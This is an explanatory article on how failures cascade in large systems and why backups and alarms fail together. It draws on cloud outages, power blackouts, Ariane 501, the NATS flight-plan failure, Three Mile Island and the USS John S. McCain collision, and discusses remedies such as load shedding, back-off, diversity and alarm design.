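Engineers eventually wrote an update that reverted the faulty code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday 13 November, first in the Asia-Pacific region and then in Europe. They updated large groups of servers together, sometimes more than half of a region. According to Kentik, traffic started to recover at around 11:20 UTC, nearly 18 hours after it had collapsed, and returned in waves. Webmail was back to normal worldwide by 14:17. Microsoft says the impact ended at 16:10, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began.

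Users' experience varied. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes e-mail arriving again at around 10:00 UTC, before Kentik detected a general recovery. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that traffic was about 6 per cent above the expected level by 18:10 UTC.

Most of the delayed mail eventually arrived. Microsoft found no permanently lost messages among its business customers, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days expired and bounced back to the senders. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) also reports that Microsoft admitted customers received the first notice about 20 minutes after the widespread impact began. According to Kentik's measurements, Exchange traffic collapsed around the world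 within 20 minutes.

The outage partly fits Infoblox's description of it as a metastable failure. Most locations stayed down after the North American peak ended and connection attempts eased overnight, which fits the definition if the peak was the trigger. But the July defect remained on the servers until Friday, so they were still unusually easy to overload. In a purer case, the backlog alone would have kept the servers down after they were sound again. The public data doesn't show how quickly Exchange would have recovered if engineers had removed the defect on Thursday evening.

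### GitHub, AWS and the Iberian power grid

A cascade can develop without a defect like Microsoft's. On 5 October 2026, a partial network failure disrupted connections between one of GitHub's datacentre regions and some databases. GitHub, which hosts software projects, needed those databases to assign jobs to the machines that build and test its users' code. According to Network Incidents, a website that explains outages from the companies' own reports, the job-assignment service waited for each broken call to time out, and the waiting calls piled up until the service ran out of memory. Jobs then shifted to a healthy region, which didn't have enough capacity and began to fail too. Meanwhile, machines that had received no job for several minutes shut down, as they normally would, and were slow to come back. For about 90 minutes, most jobs did not start within five minutes.

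In this case, waiting for a slow reply exhausted the memory, moving work to a healthy region overloaded that region, and shutting down idle machines reduced capacity while the queue was growing. Each of these actions makes sense individually.

The AWS outage of 20 October 2025 started with an error in its DNS records, which translate the names of services into network addresses. AWS used several copies of an automated program to maintain these records. Network Incidents reports that conflicting updates from two copies left an empty record for DynamoDB, a database service, in one region. According to Amazon, one copy was running late and wrote an old plan over a newer one, and the other then deleted the old plan as out of date. Programs that looked up DynamoDB's address found nothing. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to restore it by hand.

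The outage continued after that repair fixed the original fault. The system that managed AWS's rented virtual machines depended on DynamoDB, and during the failure it had lost its regular contact with many physical servers. Once DynamoDB was back, the system tried to re-establish contact with all of them, but there were so many that attempts timed out before it could finish and had to be queued again. Engineers got the system working again by limiting new work and restarting some of its machines. This is a clearer case of metastable failure than Microsoft's, because the trigger had definitely gone.

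Power grids can fail in a similar way, but overload isn't always what spreads the failure. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, traced the blackout to a cascade of rising voltage and automatic disconnections.

Generators can hold down the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Protective devices disconnect them when the voltage gets too high for the equipment. As voltage rose in Spain, some generators disconnected. The grid lost any absorption they had been providing, so the voltage climbed further and more generators disconnected. The final sequence took less than half a minute, too little time for control-room operators to understand it and respond.

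Each protective device worked as intended, as failover did at Microsoft, but passed the problem to the next part of the system. The Iberian case also shows that a remedy for one kind of cascade can be wrong for another. As the grid lost generation, automatic systems cut off some customers, the standard response when demand exceeds supply. But cutting demand also reduces the load on power lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The disconnections did not prevent the collapse.

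### Turning work away

Cutting off some customers to save the rest is called *load shedding*. Online services do it by refusing requests. In the example service with 86 working servers, each server could refuse any request that would take it above 90 per cent of its capacity. Together they would accept 77.4 of the 85 units and turn away about 9 per cent. This is more than the 4 per cent strictly necessary, but it leaves some margin. If more servers dropped out for other reasons, the remaining ones would refuse a larger share and keep running.

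The obvious drawback of shedding load is that some requests are refused. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which ones to refuse, for example whether a hospital's messages take priority over a newsletter. Refusing at random is simpler, but then the hospital's messages are as likely to be refused as any others. Shedding also uses some capacity, because a server has to receive a request before it can refuse it. Under extreme overload, the refusals alone can overwhelm the server.

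The limit also has to be lower than the load at which servers fail. Nobody at Microsoft knew that the July update had reduced that load, so a limit based on how the servers used to behave might have been too high to help. A lower limit would have been safer but would have turned users away on busy days when nothing was wrong.

Bulkheads involve a similar trade-off for whole regions. Keeping traffic inside a failing region removes one way for the failure to spread, but users there lose service even when servers elsewhere have spare capacity.

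### Slowing the retries

Clients can reduce the load by waiting longer after each failed attempt, which engineers call *back-off*. A client that retries every second makes 60 retries in a minute, while one that waits 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on makes five. Varying each wait randomly keeps thousands of clients that failed at the same time from all retrying at once.

Back-off slows the return to normal. A phone whose wait between attempts has grown to ten minutes may stay offline for up to ten minutes after the service has recovered. Back-off also doesn't reduce first attempts, and people who see no new mail tend to make more of them by refreshing the screen or restarting the program. The operator of a service often can't enforce back-off, since other companies write many of the programs that connect to the service.

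A *cap on retries* gives more certainty. In the example from Huang and colleagues, if clients could add retries of at most 10 per cent of their normal requests, the load would rise from 700 to 770 per second instead of 1,400. When the capacity returned to 1,000, the service would clear its queue and recover without help. Some requests that another attempt might have saved would fail, but 10 per cent is enough to cover the occasional lost request on an ordinary day. In a chain of services, letting only one layer retry also helps, because it prevents the three attempts at each level from multiplying to 27.

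A shorter timeout would have helped in GitHub's case because fewer calls would have been waiting in memory at once. But with a short timeout, the client also abandons calls that are merely slow, and it adds to the load if it retries them.

### Restarting without another collapse

After a collapse, operators have to restart servers while many clients are waiting. If 20 servers in the example service restart with all 85 units waiting, each faces more than four times its capacity and freezes immediately. To prevent this, operators can admit only 19 units at first and let in more as other servers return, or they can hold back traffic until at least 90 servers are ready. Both methods leave some users without service while some servers are working.

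Engineers restarting a power grid have the same problem, with less room for error because supply and demand must match at every moment. After the Iberian blackout, they started hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power, took supply from France and Morocco, and reconnected customers area by area. They finished restoring Spain's transmission grid at about four the next morning.

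Microsoft also chose a gradual restart, and said that "while this took longer, it helped ensure a stable restoration". It brought servers back in large groups, which makes sense because small groups had frozen as soon as traffic reached them. Updating half a region at once gave the returning servers a better chance of handling the backlog together, but a mistake in the hastily written update would have reached all of them.

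## Why backups fail together

Microsoft's gateway servers brought one another down because the traffic from each frozen server went to the rest. Supposedly independent backups can also fail together without affecting each other, when a single cause reaches all of them. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It means that a second or third copy of a machine usually protects less than you would calculate by assuming that the copies fail independently.

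### The beta-factor model

If two safety devices each fail on one occasion in 100, and the failure of one does not affect the chance that the other fails, both will fail together on one occasion in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely, they will fail together more often than that.

The *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, corrects the estimate with one extra number. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The number β is the fraction of a device's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other device. If each device fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is

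P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide by chance. With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the terms are 0.0005 and 0.00009, so the pair fails about six times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Shared causes account for 5 per cent of a single device's failures but about 85 per cent of the pair's.

| Arrangement, with p = 0.01 | Probability that all devices fail |
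|---|---|
| Two devices, no shared causes | 0.00010 |
| Two devices, β = 0.05 | 0.00059 |
| Three devices, β = 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Two devices, β = 0.01 | 0.00020 |

Adding a third device lowers the risk by only 15 per cent, while reducing β to 0.01 lowers it by two-thirds. The 15 per cent figure somewhat understates the benefit of a third device, because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every device, when in practice it may spare one.

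Engineers have to estimate β for a new system because they can't look it up. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions for this, which gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. Varying β alone across that range changes the answer in the example by a factor of five. Rausand and Lundteigen say that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard doesn't explain its scores.

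The model is still useful for showing where to look for shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen split a shared cause into a *root cause* and a *coupling factor*, the common property that exposes several devices to it. If a technician miscalibrates two pressure sensors, the root cause is the mistake, and the coupling factor is that one person serviced both. Other coupling factors include a common location, power supply or design. Identical software is an extreme case, because two copies of a program that receive the same input will normally produce the same error.

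### Ariane 501, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official account is the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software. One supplied the main computer with data, while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. They failed as follows:

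1. A routine for aligning the units before lift-off was still running in flight, where it had no purpose. Engineers had kept it from Ariane 4, on which it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown.
2. The routine calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large for the 16-bit integer that had to hold it, which goes up to 32,767.
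3. The backup unit registered an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. The main computer had nothing left to switch to.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer used as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the airflow tore the rocket apart.

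The programmers had known numbers could overflow. They found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the processor had to stay below 80 per cent of its capacity, and because they believed these values could not get too large, which was true on Ariane 4.

The Board traced the rule that shut down the processor to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". If a component burns out in one unit, the other is probably healthy, so switching over makes sense. Here the fault was in the design, and the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. The Board noted that they could have kept sending their best estimates.

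A ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one, because the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification. Engineers also replaced the units with software models in simulations of the complete rocket, partly because the real units had already passed separate tests.

### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

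NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, uses an automatic system to extract the British part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris stopped both the system and its backup.

The software found the point where the flight would enter British airspace and then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates that European software had added later, because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was DVL, an abbreviation that two places shared, as at Cali. Here it meant Deauville in France, but in the original plan it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

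The flight now seemed to leave Britain before entering it. The system treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself to keep bad data from the controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected too, all within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software.

The plan then blocked recovery because the upstream message system deleted a plan only after the processing system had confirmed it. This plan had not been confirmed, so it stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the processing system again each time engineers reconnected the two systems. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times, so NATS had to restrict flights.

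An on-call engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the site from home. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. Frequentis estimates it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed just under six hours after it stopped. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but it caused no reported safety incidents.

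NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names and addressed it in the design requirements, but Frequentis missed that requirement when it wrote the code. The original 2018 software happened to contain another check, unknown to NATS, that would have set the plan aside for manual processing. Frequentis left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021. None of the more than 15 million plans the system had previously processed had this combination of route and waypoints.

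NATS argued that shutting down was the safest response, because the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many. That is reasonable for the main system, but giving the backup the message that had just stopped the main system is harder to defend. Frequentis agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this. Both companies said the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures.

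### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If identical programs fail together, an obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different versions. In *N-version programming*, these versions run side by side and the majority decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

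Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

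The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst got about 99 per cent of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 cases in which two or more failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form. More than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Every common fault that the researchers first examined involved programs from both universities, so attending the same university doesn't explain the result. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone.

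Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programs had been developed casually by "classroom programmers". In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. They believed that stricter development would have eliminated most of the faults Knight and Leveson had found.

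In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Their critics had not tested whether failures were independent. The reply is partisan, but this point is correct. Its best evidence is a NASA experiment with 20 programs, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to the reply, the NASA team included one of the critics and also found that failures were not independent.

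Voting did help in both experiments. In the first, single programs failed on average in 7 of every 10,000 cases and groups of three in 0.4, or about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed several hundred times less often. In the NASA experiment, groups of three were about 30 times better than single programs. Gains of this size would be useful for many purposes, but they are far smaller than independent failures would have produced.

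The gap matters most where the requirements are extreme. In practice, US aviation rules allow critical systems on airliners no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can establish independence at that level.

Cost used to limit the method, since *N* versions cost roughly *N* times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many implementations of the same specification. If one model writes them all, that model is a coupling factor.

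### Cloudflare's three data centres

Backups can also depend on the same service without anyone noticing. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, ran its customer dashboard and other control systems in three data centres in Oregon so that if one failed, the other two could keep them running. On 2 November 2023, the largest data centre lost power, and many of the control systems stopped working. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) explains that some programs running across all three sites needed two data services that existed only in the failed one.

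Cloudflare had tested shutting down each of the other two sites, separately and together. At the largest site, it had tested shutting down only the part in the shared cluster. The two data services were outside that part, so they kept running and the test did not reveal the dependency.

### Are such failures inevitable?

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the source of the term tight coupling, also describes *interactive complexity*, in which parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. More safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

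The British failure fits this description quite well, because it took an unusual combination of route, duplicate name and software to stop the system. But NATS had foreseen the central problem, and one ordinary test would have exposed the fault in Ariane. Perrow's defenders can reply that any accident looks avoidable once somebody has explained it, and that the theory predicts only that some accident will happen. This is fair, but it makes the theory very hard to refute.

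The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), sided with Perrow and developed the case against redundancy. He argued that backups can make a system more complex, lead people to assume someone else will deal with a problem, and encourage them to take more risks because they feel protected.

In both the Ariane and British failures, a single unit would have failed in the same way, so the backup was useless but did not cause the failure. Sagan's third point fits Ariane better. Engineers accepted a rule that shut down a unit after any error because they expected another to take over. His second point applies to the rocket's testers, since those who tested the whole rocket relied on those who had tested the units. At NATS, nobody had overall charge of the incident, which probably slowed the response, but this had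 little to do with having two computers.

Researchers of *high-reliability organisations* started from the observation that some organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly, check each other's work and let whoever has the relevant knowledge make urgent decisions. The researchers saw the crews' overlapping responsibilities as a strength.

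Cloudflare's experience partly supports this view. After the outage, it reassigned engineers to remove hidden dependencies, and in February 2024 it tested a loss of the site. In March the same data centre lost power again. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024) report in *Major data center power failure (again)* that the dashboard was working again within seven minutes, without human intervention, compared with at least six hours the first time. The analytics service, which Cloudflare had not finished moving, went down again. An organisation can evidently learn to survive such a failure, but Cloudflare learned only after a serious outage. NATS kept aircraft safe throughout, but was slow to call the people who knew most about the fault.

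In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argued that both schools confuse *reliability* (a part does what its specification requires) with *safety* (the whole system avoids harm). They consider Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can often redesign a system to be simpler or less tightly coupled. They also doubt that lessons from organisations with stable, well-understood technology apply to new designs. They treat safety as a problem of control, and say designers should work out which states are dangerous and make sure that the system cannot enter them.

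This criticism fits the two software failures best. The units on Ariane worked as specified and destroyed the rocket. The British system was unreliable that day but safe, because it stopped before it could give controllers wrong data. Still, Leveson's approach depends on people carrying their requirements through to the finished product. NATS had written down the right requirement about duplicate names, but the code did not implement it.

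These cases cannot settle whether accidents are inevitable, because they attracted attention by failing. Backups that quietly do their job rarely get an inquiry.

### Making backups less alike

**Physical separation** protects against events such as fire, flooding and local power cuts. Cloudflare chose three sites far enough apart that one natural disaster was unlikely to hit them all, but close enough to copy data between them continuously, since greater distance slows copying. Separation does not protect against a shared software fault, as NATS found. Backups can also be less separate than they look. In the March 2024 power cut, four switchboards supplied Cloudflare's equipment through both main and backup routes, but all four had the wrong breaker settings.

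**Diversity** means using different designs, suppliers or programs. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but says that developing, integrating and checking different software for flight plans would cost too much. Diverse equipment is also harder to maintain, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it partly for fear of maintenance errors. Diverse versions still share any errors in their common specification. A second team working on Ariane's units would also have lacked the new trajectory, though it might have protected the variable by luck or caution.

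Two different programs can be useful even without a third to break a tie. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. This catches many errors but causes some unnecessary stops, and it misses any mistake that both programs make.

**A backup that works on a simpler principle** shares fewer causes of failure with the main system. The hardware circuits in the Therac-20 blocked the beam regardless of why the software had gone wrong. At NATS, the fault in the automatic system did not affect people typing in flight plans.

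However, a simpler backup usually does less. Manual entry at NATS had less than a tenth of the normal capacity. The company estimated that raising this to 80 per cent in the seven busiest months would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. Even if that prevented the entire cost of a failure like the one in 2023, it would pay for itself only if such failures happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much typing to introduce dangerous errors. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel agreed that full manual backup was not justified, but asked NATS to look for other ways to keep more aircraft flying.

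## Why operators do not see a failure developing

A working backup can hide the failure it is covering for. Everything that depends on the backup keeps running normally, so operators may not learn of the original fault until the backup runs out. Operators can also miss a failure because a display shows the command and not the result, the alarm software has stopped, or a control's effect has changed without their noticing.

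### 33 Thomas Street, 1991: six hours on batteries

In 1991, AT&T's telephone building at 33 Thomas Street in Lower Manhattan carried the lines that connected New York's air traffic controllers to their radars and radios. The transmission equipment ran on 48 volts of direct current. Devices called rectifiers produced it from the alternating current supply and also charged a set of batteries on the same circuit.

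On the hot morning of 17 September, the power company asked AT&T to run the building on its own diesel generators for the day. *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control* (Horn, 2026) reconstructs what followed. A supervisor switched to the generators at 10:10 a.m. A voltage spike tripped a protective relay that workers had misadjusted during a recent modernisation, and the rectifiers on the 20th floor shut off. The batteries took over at once. The voltage dropped by a few volts, then held steady, and no call was lost.

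At about 4:30 p.m. the staff had difficulty switching back to street power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Phone Failure Prompts Calls for Regulations*, this was how they discovered the rectifier fault and the nearly empty batteries. The batteries ran out before anyone could fix the fault. Time reported that the first sign of trouble at AT&T's network centre in New Jersey was a traffic display that changed colour at about 5 p.m.

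The outage blocked about five million calls and 80 per cent of the Federal Aviation Administration's phone circuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems* (1991). GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993) reports that it cancelled or delayed 1,174 flights, affecting 85,000 passengers, and that full service took more than seven hours to return.

Some press reports attribute the first fault to the generator, but Horn and a Tech Monitor report from the time attribute it to the rectifiers. Horn's version seems more likely, because the building's three main telephone switches had separate power plants and kept running. A generator failure should have affected those too.

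The building had alarms for this. Horn describes an indicator lamp that had burned out, an alarm circuit with a 25-inch metal strap missing, and a bell that somebody had clamped so that it rang too softly to hear. Nobody had checked the circuit since June 1990. The Federal Communications Commission found that everyone who normally monitored the alarms was at a training session on a new alarm system that day.

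The missing strap went unnoticed for so long because the wire carried current only during a fault. The lack of a signal could mean either that there was no fault or that the circuit was broken, so it was as ambiguous as the lack of an e-mail in Brühl. If the wire had carried current all the time, and the alarm had sounded when the current stopped, the missing strap would have triggered the alarm immediately.

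Voltage was also the wrong thing to watch, since the whole purpose of the batteries was to keep it steady. The current in the batteries would have been a better guide. It changed direction at 10:10, when they stopped charging and began to discharge, and it could have told the staff roughly how long they had:

time left = charge remaining ÷ discharge current

### Three Mile Island, 1979: a light that showed a command

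In the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to the steam generators. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water with steam above it, kept the pressure up. A relief valve on top opened if the pressure rose too high. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system contained.

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. The pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within eight seconds, all as designed. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open and coolant kept pouring out.

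A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the light, and from then on they misread almost everything else:

1. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
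2. The pressure was falling, which suggested a leak, but the level in the pressuriser was rising, which suggested too much water. The operators' training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure.
3. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
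4. Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops. Steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the tank looked full while the reactor was emptying.

There were many other signs. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, and under one emergency procedure 200°F indicated an open valve. But the valve or a neighbouring one had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew was used to readings near 200. Water collected in the basement of the containment building. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, sensors above the core exceeded the top of their scale after about 32 minutes, and the operators attributed this to broken instruments.

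Each of these explanations was reasonable to anyone who believed the valve had closed. At 6:22 a.m. the operators shut a second valve in the same line, two hours and 22 minutes after the first had opened. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and later inspections showed that about half of the core had melted.

The President's Commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not interfered with the emergency pumps. Other investigators therefore called the accident an operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one, but did not think this was the fundamental cause. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a plant with the same make of reactor, had seen the same combination of readings after a relief valve stuck open, and they too had interfered with the emergency cooling.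 That reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and its crew closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that the same mistake could be very serious elsewhere, and asked for clear instructions to operators. The operators still had no such instructions when the accident happened thirteen months later.

The Davis-Besse incident is strong evidence for the Commission's view. Two crews at different plants made the same mistake, so the cause was probably something they had in common, and both operated a reactor design that gave misleading readings.

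### The 2003 blackout: alarms that stopped without a sign

FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had a program that gave its control-room operators visual and audible signals when something changed on the grid, according to IT World Canada. The program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003. The screens still showed data, and the operators received no warning that new alarms had stopped arriving.

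The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes another backup that failed for the same reason as the original. At 2:41 the server that ran the alarm program went down. A second server took over its work, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later. The failure alerted the company's computer technicians, who restarted the servers and thought by 3:08 that they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming through.

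Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies called about disturbances that FirstEnergy's operators could not see on their own system. Soon after 4:05, the loss of a fourth line, Sammis-Star, started the overload cascade that left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power.

The regional coordinator, whose job included monitoring FirstEnergy's grid from outside, was also short of information. An analyst there had serviced a tool that updated its data every five minutes but had not properly restored it. "Thinking the system had been successfully restored, the analyst went to lunch," according to the official report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

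Sources disagree about how much of the blackout to blame on the alarm program. BTW Media objects that the popular account makes a long chain of failures look like one software fault, and notes that the grid was still within its limits shortly before 3:05, about 50 minutes after the program went down. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the organisation that set the industry's reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It blames decisions by people and organisations, such as those that let trees grow too close to the lines.

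Working alarms would have alerted the operators to the first lost line an hour before the cascade began, though the trees would still have been untrimmed. The Task Force thought that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, and an hour might have been enough time to do it. But FirstEnergy had not prepared its operators to cut so much demand quickly, so they might not have done it.

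### USS John S. McCain, 2017: steering from the wrong console

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was heading to Singapore at 18 knots and overtaking the tanker Alnic MC. The helmsman was handling both the steering and the engines. The captain ordered a second sailor, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the engines so that the helmsman could concentrate on steering.

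NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* concludes that a crew member mistakenly transferred the steering to the lee helm as well. The system was in a backup manual mode, which lacked the usual safeguard against accidental transfers. The helmsman found the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering, although the steering worked from the lee helm the whole time.

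A second mix-up involved the engines. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* explains that the crew had "un-ganged" the throttles, which separated the controls for the left and right propellers. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right propeller kept its old speed and turned the ship left, across the tanker's path. Sailors at the emergency steering position in the stern then briefly turned the rudder left too. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman's report, according to GlobalSpec. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

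A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode of a machine, taken while the machine is in another. The crew's actions would have worked earlier, but they did not realize that the console where they turned the wheel no longer controlled the rudder, or that the throttles were no longer linked, so moving one slowed only one propeller.

In *Automation Surprises* (1997), Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described how often this happens to airline pilots, who asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They argued that designers had given machines more modes and more freedom to act without giving people feedback to match. People therefore tend to discover a mode change from its consequences. On the McCain, the consequence was a turn towards another ship, and the crew had three minutes to work out why.

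The Navy at first blamed the crew. The NTSB, whose findings PassageMaker reproduces, spread the responsibility more widely: the touch-screen design made the errors more likely, the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control, the training was inadequate, and the crew, particularly the lee helmsman, were badly fatigued. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, traces the problem further back, to a way of buying software in which sailors try a system only when it is too late to change its basic design. A better-rested crew might well have sorted out the controls in three minutes, but warship crews are often tired, and designers should plan for that.

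### Too many alarms

Operators can also miss a failure because the system reports too much at once. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, later said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The panel was hard to use even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor testified that it had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

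In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than one operator can manage. ISA 18.2, an American standard for alarm systems, gives more than 10 alarms in ten minutes as an example of such a rate. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial companies, rates fewer than 10 alarms in the ten minutes after a serious disturbance as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as excessive. For normal running, it recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes.

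Real plants have far exceeded these limits. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. If they shared the alarms equally, each operator had less than five seconds to read an alarm, understand it and decide what to do.

The limits in both documents come mainly from practical experience, and the figure of 10 is approximate. Ten alarms from one broken pump are easier to handle than three that seem to contradict each other. The worst problem at Three Mile Island was this kind of contradiction, because the pressure and level readings appeared to indicate two different faults.

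### Better displays, and the objection to them

The most direct remedy for the misleading light at Three Mile Island is a switch on the valve, so that the light shows whether the valve is open. American regulators required this after the accident. The switch can fail too, so a careful designer displays both the command sent to the valve and its measured position, and highlights any mismatch.

A display can also show how much of its capacity the automation is using. Suppose a pump tops up a leaking tank and can deliver 100 litres a minute. If the leak starts at zero and grows by 10 litres a minute every hour, the level stays on target for ten hours and then begins to fall. An alarm on the level would sound only after that, whereas an alarm set at 70 per cent of the pump's capacity would sound after seven hours, leaving three for repairs. The batteries in New York needed an alarm of this kind,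 and a bell that people could hear.

Alarm systems also need monitoring. At FirstEnergy, a separate program could have sent a test event through the alarm software every minute and sounded a buzzer in the control room if no alarm came out. The operators would have known by about 2:16 that their alarms weren't working, some 50 minutes before they lost the first line. Checking only whether the server was running would have missed the fault at first, because the server stayed up for almost half an hour after the alarm program stalled. The test program can also break down, so at some point a person has to test the whole chain by hand. Nobody at 33 Thomas Street had done this for 15 months.

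A serious objection to all of these remedies is that they give operators more to look at. If a plant has 1,000 alarms and each gives a false signal once in 1,000 days, the operators get one false alarm a day on average. With 2,000 alarms they get two, and each false alarm gives them a reason to take the next alarm less seriously. The operators at Three Mile Island already had enough readings to identify the leak but explained them away, so a few more might have made little difference.

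Ranking alarms helps operators notice the important ones. A common recommendation is to give about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, 15 per cent medium and the rest low, and to suppress those that merely follow from a fault the operators already know about. But someone has to choose the ranks before an accident, and will probably choose them with expected accidents in mind. At Three Mile Island, water in the basement set off an alarm 11 minutes into the accident. On an ordinary day that alarm might mean a dripping pipe, so a sensible engineer could have ranked it low.

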